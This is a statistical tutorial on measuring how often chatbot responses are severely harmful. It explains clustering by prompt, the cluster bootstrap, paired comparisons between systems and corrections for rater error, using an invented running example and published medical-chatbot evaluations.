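An evaluator needs about 300 independent responses, none of them severe, to show with a one-sided limit that the rate of severe responses is below 1%. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval requires nearly 370. If even one response is severe, the evaluator has to recalculate with a larger total.

### Ten responses to one prompt

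All these formulas assume that the responses are independent, but the company's are not. Thirteen of its 32 severe responses came from two prompts. If the company had chosen other prompts in place of those two, the severe count could easily have been 19.

The within-prompt correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the verdicts on responses to the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on responses to different prompts, and 1 if all ten responses to a prompt always receive the same verdict. The company can estimate it from its counts. Each of the 32 severe responses has nine others from the same prompt, which makes 288 comparisons. The other response is also severe in 100 of these, or 35%, compared with 8% for a response picked at random. The correlation is therefore roughly (0.35 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 0.3.

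With *m* responses to each prompt, the variance of the overall share grows by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 400 responses therefore give about as much information as 400 / 3.7 = 108 independent ones. Using 108 instead of 400 in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 4.2% to 14.7%, almost twice as wide as before. If the company has promised to release the chatbot only if fewer than 6% of responses are severe, its data are compatible with rates from well below that limit to more than twice the limit.

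| Within-prompt correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 5.7% to 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 5.0% to 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 108 | 4.2% to 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 3.7% to 16.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 2.8% to 20.5% |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller compared standard errors with and without clustering on three tests he ran on Anthropic's models. One was MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Clustering the ten versions of each question multiplied the standard error by 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased it by only a tenth, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every test.

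Many evaluations seem to omit the correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing that found that standard errors were 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluations of language models. The company's naive standard error of 1.36 percentage points would be 48% too small.

The company needs the correction only if it wants to generalise to other prompts. If it cares only about these 40, for example because it runs them on every new version, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. Only the variation among the ten responses to each prompt matters, and the interval narrows to about 5.8–10.2%. Evaluators should state which interval they are reporting, because readers will usually assume the result applies to other prompts too.

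### More prompts or more responses

When prompts differ this much, extra responses to the same prompts soon add little. If the company generated 100 responses to each of its 40 prompts, the 4,000 responses would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones, compared with 108 now. The effective sample from 40 prompts can't exceed 40 / 0.3, or about 133, however many responses the company generates. Using 100 prompts with four responses each would give an effective sample of 211, with the same 400 responses to read as now.

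Miller reaches a similar result for questions whose chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. He also advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier results. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions.

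Clustering matters most when an evaluation has no severe responses. If none of the 400 responses had been severe, the naive upper limit would be just under 1%. It would be 3.4% with a correlation of 0.3 and 8.8% with a correlation of 1. The company could not tell which limit applied, because data without severe responses contain no information about how they cluster. It would have to use a correlation from an earlier evaluation and report that it did.

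### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole prompts, so it accounts for clustering without a formula for the design effect. It also gives intervals for kappa. For the severe share, the company draws 40 prompts with replacement, each with all ten responses. On the invented data, the interval is about 3.5% to 13.5%.

Resampling prompts is easy to adapt to weighted samples, medians or differences between systems, and it works when prompts have different numbers of responses. Its weakness is that it can only reuse the prompts in the sample, so no resample can contain a prompt worse than the worst one in the sample. With 40 prompts, about 36% of the resamples will omit the worst prompt, and some others will include it two or three times. If two of the 40 prompts account for 40% of the severe responses, the interval depends heavily on those two.

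Having few prompts also makes the interval too narrow. Resampling *J* prompts shrinks the estimated variance by a factor of (*J* − 1)/*J*. This is trivial with 40 prompts, but with five it removes a fifth of the variance and makes the interval about a tenth too narrow. Having seen only five prompts adds further error. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations with clustered questions that clustered standard errors also gave incorrect intervals for small data sets. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate. Such a model can help, but with five prompts its results will depend heavily on the evaluator's assumptions about how prompts vary, so writing more prompts is safer.

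### Severe harm in NOHARM

NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of requests for specialist advice, has a design much like the running example. It contains 100 medical cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with physician-approved changes to details that should not affect the right advice, which makes 1,100 tasks in total. An AI grader matched each system's advice to the physicians' ratings of possible actions.

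The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a test that the patient needed. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have made a potentially severe error in 37% of the cases.

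The rates are per case, and each case has about 42 rated actions on average, so they are much higher than rates per action would be. The grader was also strict about omissions and often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Wu and colleagues say that the rates are indicators for their selected cases, not estimates of how often patients would come to harm.

The within-case correlations were between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the design effect is between 6 and 9.5, so the 1,100 tasks provide as much information as about 116 to 183 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would have made the confidence intervals two and a half to three times too narrow.

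Wu and colleagues used a stratified cluster bootstrap instead. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled cases within each specialty, keeping all versions of a case together. Every resample therefore has ten cases per specialty, and the interval doesn't include uncertainty about which specialties doctors ask about. This is reasonable because they fixed the number of cases per specialty when they designed the benchmark. However, with only ten cases per specialty, the intervals are about 5% too narrow by the (*J* − 1)/*J* rule.

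If each of the 100 cases counted as one independent observation, the Wilson interval would be roughly 1% to 8% for the lowest rate and 17% to 34% for the highest. Averaging over the variants makes the real uncertainty somewhat smaller. The best and worst systems clearly differ, but systems a few percentage points apart may not. The lowest of the 24 measured rates is also likely to be a little too low, because chance usually contributes to a system ranking first.

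### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

Suppose the company revises its chatbot and tests the new version on the same 40 prompts, again with ten responses each. The new version gives 16 severe responses, or 4%. Allowing for clustering, its confidence interval is about 2.1% to 7.6%, which overlaps the old version's 4.2% to 14.7%.

The versions may not be equally dangerous, even though their intervals overlap. Checking for overlap is too strict a test of a difference, even for two unrelated samples. If both shares have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping only when the shares are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The company should calculate one interval for the difference between the shares and check whether it includes zero.

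Testing both versions on the same prompts allows a still better comparison. The 14 prompts that produced any severe responses were:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New version | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
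| Difference | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The new version did better on ten prompts, worse on two, and the same on the rest. The average difference is 0.4 severe responses in ten, or 4 percentage points. To find its standard error, the company takes the standard deviation of the 40 differences, including the 26 zeros not shown in the table, and divides it by √40. This gives 1.55 points, so the interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 7 points. If the company had treated the two versions' results as unrelated, the standard error would have been 2.95 points and the interval −1.8 to 9.8, which includes zero.

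Pairing helps because prompts that are dangerous for one version tend to be dangerous for the other, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. If *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results on each prompt, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here *r* is 0.88, a high correlation, as one would expect for two versions of the same chatbot. Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 and says that pairing would cut the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half. He calls the reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions or answers. Evaluators should publish results for each prompt, because readers can't calculate a paired interval from the two overall rates alone.

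When each system gives one response per prompt, evaluators can compare two systems with McNemar's test. The test ignores prompts where both responses were safe or both were unsafe, and checks whether the unsafe responses to the remaining prompts are split evenly between the systems. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) used it to compare five chatbots' nutrition advice. The share of safe answers ranged from 75.9% for Doubao to 89.7% for DeepSeek, but no two chatbots differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

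Those percentages fit 58 questions, with 14 unsafe answers from Doubao and six from DeepSeek. If Doubao also failed all six questions that DeepSeek failed, there would be eight questions that only Doubao failed and none that only DeepSeek failed, and the uncorrected *p*-value would be 0.008. If both models failed only two of the same questions, the split would be 12 to 4 and the *p*-value 0.077. The same two headline rates can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a difference, depending on how many questions both models failed.

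A non-significant result is also not evidence that systems are equally safe. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) put 30 questions about mouth ulcers to five chatbots and found 16 potentially unsafe answers out of 150. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several systems, gave a *p*-value of 0.565, but the researchers rightly warn that this does not establish equivalence. Each chatbot gave between two and five unsafe answers to the 30 questions, too few to rule out a large difference. Raising the threshold to exclude five answers of minor severity lowered the *p*-value to 0.078, because those answers did not follow the same pattern across chatbots as the more serious ones.

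When evaluators compare many systems, some differences will be statistically significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, reanalysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Evaluators with several systems can use a joint model, such as the standard repeated-measures analysis of variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this method gives the same answer as the paired test when there are only two systems.

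### Fifty questions and five chatbots

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, an audit by Tiller and colleagues. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. The experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, a total of 49.6%.

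BMJ Group's press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance, so the label is broader than "harmful". The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. "Half of answers" refers only to answers to these questions, so the claim is much narrower than the headline suggests.

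Each question appears five times in the data, once per chatbot. The abstract mentions no adjustment for this, and one of its results suggests there was none. It reports that Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected, with a *z*-score of 2.07 (*p* = 0.038). A standard test that treats all 250 answers as independent gives that score if 15 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, compared with the 9.8 expected. The press release says 29 of the 50 (58%) were highly problematic, but that would produce a *z*-score of more than 7, so the 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers.

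Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes the interval for the overall rate too narrow. The Wilson interval for 49 highly problematic answers out of 250 is 15.2% to 25.0%. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and the interval would widen to 13.3% to 27.8%. Some correlation is likely, because 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions.

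Comparisons between subjects also look more certain than they are, because each subject had only ten questions. The *z*-scores were 4.35 for nutrition, 3.74 for athletic performance, −2.12 for cancer and −2.57 for vaccines, where a positive score means worse than expected. If they come from the same kind of test, a design effect of 2.2 would shrink them to about 2.9, 2.5, −1.4 and −1.7. The poor results for nutrition and athletic performance would still stand out, but the good results for cancer and vaccines could be due to the choice of questions.

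For comparisons between chatbots, the error is probably in the opposite direction. All five answered the same questions, so a paired test would have removed the differences in difficulty and might have given stronger evidence against Grok. But the overall test showed no significant difference among the five (*p* = 0.566), and multiplying Grok's p-value of 0.038 by five, the simplest correction for testing each chatbot separately, gives 0.19. The finding about Grok is therefore weak unless a paired analysis of the 50 questions supports it.

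## Allowing for rater error in the reported share

The confidence intervals for the company's 8% treat all of the first clinician's grades as correct. They show how much the share could vary if she graded other responses in the same way, but they don't account for severe responses she misses or harmless ones she calls severe. Grading more responses doesn't correct these errors. If she graded 40,000 and again called 8% severe, a simple interval would narrow to between 7.7% and 8.3%, which would exclude the true rate if that were 10%.

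Official statistics have had the same problem. According to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), the US Department of Agriculture's survey estimate of the number of farms in 2007 differed from its census figure by more than sampling error could explain. The survey had misclassified some farms as non-farms and, less often, non-farms as farms.

### The double-sampling estimate

The usual way to allow for rater error is to classify every item with a cheap, fallible method, then classify a random subset again with a more expensive method that researchers take to be correct. Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, credits this design, called double sampling, to papers that Tenenbein published from 1970 to 1972. Here the first clinician is the fallible method, and an expert panel provides the reference grade.

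Evans, Guttman and colleagues credit Bross (1954) with showing that a correction needs both the false-positive and the false-negative rate. The panel therefore also has to grade responses that the first clinician did not call severe. In the running example, it grades all 100 responses in the overlap sample without seeing either clinician's grades.

| First clinician | Panel: severe | Panel: not severe | Total |
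|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Not severe | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The panel upholds six of her eight severe grades, including all five on which the second clinician agreed. It also finds four severe responses among the other 92. The second clinician had graded one of these severe, but both missed the other three, so settling their disagreements would not have uncovered them.

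The estimate uses the formula given earlier for re-rated samples, with the panel in place of the second clinician. Here *p* is the share of all 400 responses that the first clinician called severe, *c* the share of those grades that the panel upholds, and *m* the share of the rest that it calls severe:

corrected share = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *m* = 0.08 × 6/8 + 0.92 × 4/92 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 10%

In effect, the company treats each response she graded severe as having a 75% chance of being severe, and every other response as having a 4.3% chance. It then averages these chances over all 400 responses.

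The corrected share equals the panel's own share, 10 of 100, only because the first clinician called 8% severe in both the overlap sample and the full set. If the sample had included 12 of her severe grades, and the panel had upheld nine of them and found four severe responses among the other 88, the panel's share would have been 13%. The corrected share would have been 10.2%, because the formula weights her severe grades by their 8% share of the full set.

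The clinicians have to submit their grades before they learn the panel's. Erdem warns that changing the fallible results to match the true ones would exaggerate their accuracy. If the first clinician changed her four missed cases to severe after seeing the panel's grades, *m* would drop to zero in the overlap sample. Her mistakes in the other 300 responses would remain, but the correction would no longer allow for them.

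### The missed cases matter most

The corrected share has three sources of random error: the upheld share, the missed share and the first clinician's overall share. If *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of severe and other grades that the panel checked, and *N* is the total number of responses, the squared standard error is approximately:

*p*² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₀ + (*c* − *m*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

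| Source of error | Contribution | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld severe grades, 6 of 8 | 0.00015 | 24% |
| Missed cases, 4 of 92 | 0.00038 | 61% |
| First clinician's severe share, 32 of 400 | 0.00009 | 15% |

The total variance is 0.00062, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%, compared with 5.7% to 11.1% before the correction. The correction raises the estimate by two points and makes the interval nearly twice as wide because the company no longer assumes that the first clinician is always right.

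The missed cases add the most uncertainty because their rate applies to 368 of the 400 responses. The Wilson interval for 4 of 92 is 1.7% to 10.7%, so the first clinician may have missed between 6 and 39 severe responses in the full set. Unlimited further grading by her would reduce the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.3 percentage points, while having the panel grade 200 responses instead of 100 would reduce it to 1.9.

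An enriched sample helps little here. If the panel checked all 32 severe grades and 68 of the others, it would know the upheld share more precisely but the missed share less precisely, and the standard error would still be about 2.5 points. Separating the 368 other grades into moderate and milder ones works better. Suppose three of the four missed cases were among the 12 responses in the overlap sample that the first clinician had graded moderate. If the panel checked about 20 severe, 30 moderate and 50 milder grades, the standard error would be about 2.0 points. The company would need a pilot to know in advance how the missed cases were distributed.

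With only four missed cases and two overturned severe grades, a bootstrap is safer than the formula, which assumes roughly normal errors and puts the same margin on both sides. Another sample could easily have eight missed cases but could not have fewer than zero. The company should resample whole prompts, as before, and repeat the correction each time. Resampling single responses also gives about 5% to 15%, but it ignores clustering. Multiplying the third source of error by the design effect of 3.7 widens the formula's interval to about 4% to 16%. The interval would be wider still if her mistakes also cluster by prompt.

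A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty if the panel finds no missed cases, just as it can't when raters never disagree. The Wilson upper limit for 0 missed cases out of 92 is 4%, so missed cases could still add almost four percentage points to the share.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published another correction, for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It uses the test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it identifies as negative. Measured against the panel's ratings, the first clinician's sensitivity is 6/10 = 0.60 and her specificity is 88/90 = 0.978.

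If the true share of severe responses is *θ*, her severe grades come from two groups. She detects a share *Se* of the truly severe responses and wrongly flags a share 1 − *Sp* of the others:

*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.08 − 0.022) / 0.578 = 10%

The same formula shows whether an uncorrected share is too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The first clinician's false alarms and missed severe responses would cancel out at a true rate of 5.3%. At a true rate of 10%, she would report 8% on average. At 1%, she would report 2.8% on average, because she would raise more false alarms than she missed severe responses.

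These error rates also shrink the gap between two chatbots' reported shares, on average to 58% of the true gap. A safety improvement can therefore look smaller than it is, even if the same clinician grades both systems with perfect consistency.

### Why the two corrections can differ

Both methods give an estimate of 10%, but their precision differs. All intervals in the table are simple normal intervals that treat the responses as independent. For Rogan–Gladen, the reported share comes from the 300 responses outside the overlap sample. The first clinician rated 24 of these (8%) as severe.

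| Method | Estimate | Standard error, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician's 400 grades, uncorrected | 8% | 1.4 | 5.3% to 10.7% |
| Panel's 100 grades alone | 10% | 3.0 | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| Double sampling | 10% | 2.5 | 5.1% to 14.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | 4.5 | 1.1% to 18.9% |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than the one we would get by discarding the 300 extra grades. The method uses the panel only to estimate the first clinician's error rates and leaves out the panel's direct estimate of the share, ten severe responses in a random 100. Its sensitivity estimate is also based on only those ten responses, and dividing by 0.578 magnifies every error. A version that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples gives an interval of about 1% to 20%.

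*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with prediction-powered inference and proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Prediction-powered inference takes the share calculated from the fallible grades and adds the average gap between reference and fallible grades. In the company's data, its best-tuned version has the same standard error as double sampling.

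Their result requires the reference-graded items to be a random subset of the items under evaluation. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan–Gladen for cases where they are not. Suppose the company wants to reuse the panel's results for its revised chatbot, and the first clinician graded 4% of that chatbot's items severe. Double sampling with the old values of *c* and *m* would give 7.2%, while Rogan–Gladen with her old sensitivity and specificity would give 3.1%.

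The 7.2% is hard to believe because it is based on the assumption that she missed as many severe responses as before, even though the new chatbot appears safer. But the 3.1% is right only if her sensitivity stayed the same. If the revision removed the obvious dangers and left the subtle ones, she would miss a larger share of the severe responses that remained. Having the panel grade a random sample of the new responses avoids both assumptions.

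### Corrections in recent AI evaluations

Recent AI evaluations mostly apply these methods to language-model judges, but the arithmetic is the same for a human rater. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a labelled set, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to its judgements on 65,704 pairs.

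Their bootstrap resampled 82 papers, which kept related pairs together. Each time, it also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, so the intervals include uncertainty about the judge's accuracy as well as the choice of papers. The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes the judge is equally accurate across all pairs.

With three false alarms in 94, any reported share below 3.2% would give a negative corrected share, which they set to zero. This seriously limits the correction's use for severity ratings, since severe responses may be that rare. A corrected share of zero would mean only that false alarms could explain all the responses the judge flagged.

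*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it used a model to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For film recommendations, only three of the labelled examples were titles missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

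The catalogue study also shows why evaluators should report both kinds of error. Its judge made eight false positives and 16 false negatives, but its rate was only four percentage points too low because the false positives offset half of the false negatives. The first clinician made two false positives and four false negatives, so her rate is only two points too low. But anyone who used her grades to decide which responses to fix would miss four in ten of the severe ones.

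People labelled the catalogue examples on a form that showed the model's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this pulls labels towards the model's verdicts, so the model's measured error rates are probably too low and the correction too small. The company avoids this by hiding the model's verdicts from its panel.

### When no reference grade can be defended

A correction converts the first clinician's grades to the standard of whoever provides the reference grades. If the company used the second clinician as the reference instead of the panel, the same formula would give 0.08 × 5/8 + 0.92 × 1/92, or 6%, which is two points below the reported 8% rather than two points above it. A panel is a reasonable reference when its members have relevant expertise that the raters lack, or more time and information. It is less reasonable when experts hold incompatible standards, as the three psychiatrists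 in the study by Jafari and colleagues may have.

Without a defensible reference, the company can report each rater's share, 8% and 6% in the overlap sample, or the bounds of 5% and 9% from the disputed responses. Those bounds leave out mistakes that both clinicians made. The company can calculate wider bounds by putting a range of plausible error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the first clinician recognises between 50% and 90% of severe responses and wrongly flags up to 4% of the others, a reported 8% could mean a true share of 4.7% to 16%. These wider bounds depend on judgement, so the company should choose the error rates before calculating the result.

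### Leaving out one rater at a time

Evaluators with several raters can repeat the analysis, leaving out one rater at a time. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, September 2026) used this method to check a comparison between an AI system and practising audiologists. The AI and the audiologists conducted text consultations with a simulated patient in the same 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. Four audiologists graded the transcripts, two per transcript, without knowing which came from the AI.

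The AI scored an average of 1.35 points higher than the human audiologists on a 5-point quality scale. The researchers had decided in advance to call the result robust if the AI still scored higher after they removed any one rater.

| Rater | AI's advantage in this rater's own grades | Advantage without this rater (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.19 | 1.36 (1.16 to 1.57) |
| R2 | 0.64 | 1.60 (1.38 to 1.82) |
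| R3 | 2.34 | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.27) |
| R4 | 1.38 | 1.32 (1.07 to 1.57) |

The AI keeps its lead whichever rater is left out, but the size of the lead varies between raters. R3's ratings gave the AI an advantage more than three times as large as R2's did. The leave-one-out figures vary less, from 1.10 to 1.60, because each averages the other three raters. Evaluators should therefore also report each rater's results separately.

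The analysis also changed one of the study's secondary findings. The AI's advantage was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but R3 graded only Chinese consultations. Without R3's grades, the Chinese figure fell to about 1.3, which roughly halved the gap between languages. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether R3 was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more. If R3's grades were right, removing them makes the estimate less accurate.

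Leaving out raters one at a time can't reveal a bias they all share. All four raters used a rubric that the researchers had also used to develop the AI, so the raters may all have rewarded the behaviour it had learned to produce. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blinding doesn't solve this problem.

The robustness check also covered only the overall quality score and left out seven yes-or-no safety items. The single-rater ICC on those items ranged from 0.024 to 0.332, partly because most answers were "yes". Both raters judged the advice on escalating care inappropriate in 17 human consultations and one AI consultation. Anyone reporting such a count in a safety evaluation would need to recompute it leaving out each rater in turn.

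When the share of severe responses is recalculated with one rater left out, the rule for combining grades must still work. If the rule is a majority vote among three raters, dropping one leaves two who can tie, so the rule would have to change as well as the raters. Averaging the raters' individual severe shares avoids this. With only two raters, leaving one out gives the other's share.

### Models with rater effects

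A statistical model can estimate how strict each rater is. In a common version, the log-odds that a rater calls a response severe are the sum of an overall level, an effect for the response and an effect for the rater. This is useful when raters grade different batches, because it distinguishes a strict rater from a batch with more severe responses. It works only if enough responses have grades from more than one rater.

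Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, advise researchers to decide first whether they are interested in these particular raters or in a wider population of raters. For particular raters, the model estimates a fixed effect for each one. For a wider population, it treats the raters as a sample and estimates how much raters vary, which requires more raters than the company's two. With either model, the adjusted share would describe an average rater's standard, which could still be too strict or too lenient.

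Latent class models estimate the true share and each rater's error rates without any reference grade. Two raters aren't enough, because their yes-or-no table contains only three independent numbers and the model has five unknowns: the true share, two sensitivities and two specificities. With three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, assuming the raters make mistakes independently.

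That assumption often fails. In the running example, each clinician missed four of the ten responses the panel rated severe. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have both missed 1.6 of the ten on average, but they both missed three. A latent class model would tend to classify such responses as harmless and so underestimate the severe share.

### A model results paragraph

The company could report its results as follows:

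> A clinician graded the potential harm of 400 chatbot responses, ten to each of 40 prompts, and called 32 severe (8.0%; 95% confidence interval 4.2% to 14.7%, allowing for clustering by prompt). A second clinician graded a random 100 of these responses without seeing the first grades. The two gave the same grade to 76 (linear weighted kappa 0.70, 0.59 to 0.81). Both called 5 responses severe, the first alone called another 3 severe, the second alone called another 1 severe, and neither called the remaining 91 severe (kappa 0.69, about 0.3 to 0.94; specific agreement on "severe" 0.71). These intervals for agreement may be too narrow because they treat responses as independent. An expert panel then graded the same 100 without seeing either clinician's grades. It upheld 6 of the first clinician's 8 severe grades and found 4 severe responses among the other 92, including 3 that both clinicians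 had missed. Correcting for these errors by double sampling gave an estimated severe share of 10% (about 4% to 16%, with partial allowance for clustering). The company fixed the severity threshold and the method of correction before grading began.

The paragraph gives both the corrected and original shares, with the counts used to calculate them. Readers who reject the panel as a reference can still use the clinicians' grades.

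### What readers need to check the result

The best-known guidance on reporting studies of rater agreement is the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011. The 15 items in the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) cover agreement between raters, so evaluators who report a corrected severity share have to add some details of their own.

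| What to report | What readers can check with it | GRRAS item |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' number, training and experience, and the wider group they represent | Whether they could recognise the harms, and whom the agreement figures describe | 4, 6, 11, 12 |
| How many responses received one, two or more grades, and why | Whether the check included enough severe responses | 6, 11 |
| How evaluators chose the overlap sample | Whether the results need weights | 7 |
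| What each rater saw, in what order, and whether they worked independently | Whether an earlier grade could have influenced a later one | 8, 9 |
| The statistical analysis, and which choices came before the data | Whether evaluators could have picked a favourable measure or rule | 10 |
| Agreement with confidence intervals | Whether the agreement is precise enough to be useful | 13 |
| What the results mean in practice | Whether rater error could change a decision, such as a release limit of 6% | 14 |
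| The full tables of grades | Every agreement measure and the effect of other thresholds | 15 |
| The rubric, the panel's members and how they settled their own disagreements | Whether the reference grade deserves that name | Not specifically covered |
| Upheld and missed cases, the correction formula and the number of responses per prompt | The corrected share and its interval | Not specifically covered |

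Evaluators should use this list before they collect any grades. Gerke and colleagues describe a student who sought statistical help after two raters had already assessed 2,625 stained samples from just five blood vessels in three patients. A third rater had assessed images of the same vessels by another method, with no repeat readings. The planned analysis did not suit such closely related data, and as far as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement results were never published.

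A report that follows GRRAS in full can still describe a poor study, because the guidelines cover what researchers should disclose, not how they should design the work. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026), published in July, sets out a plan for the literature review that will inform a revised version of the guidelines. The review of methods excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so evaluators who use a language model as a rater may still need separate guidance.
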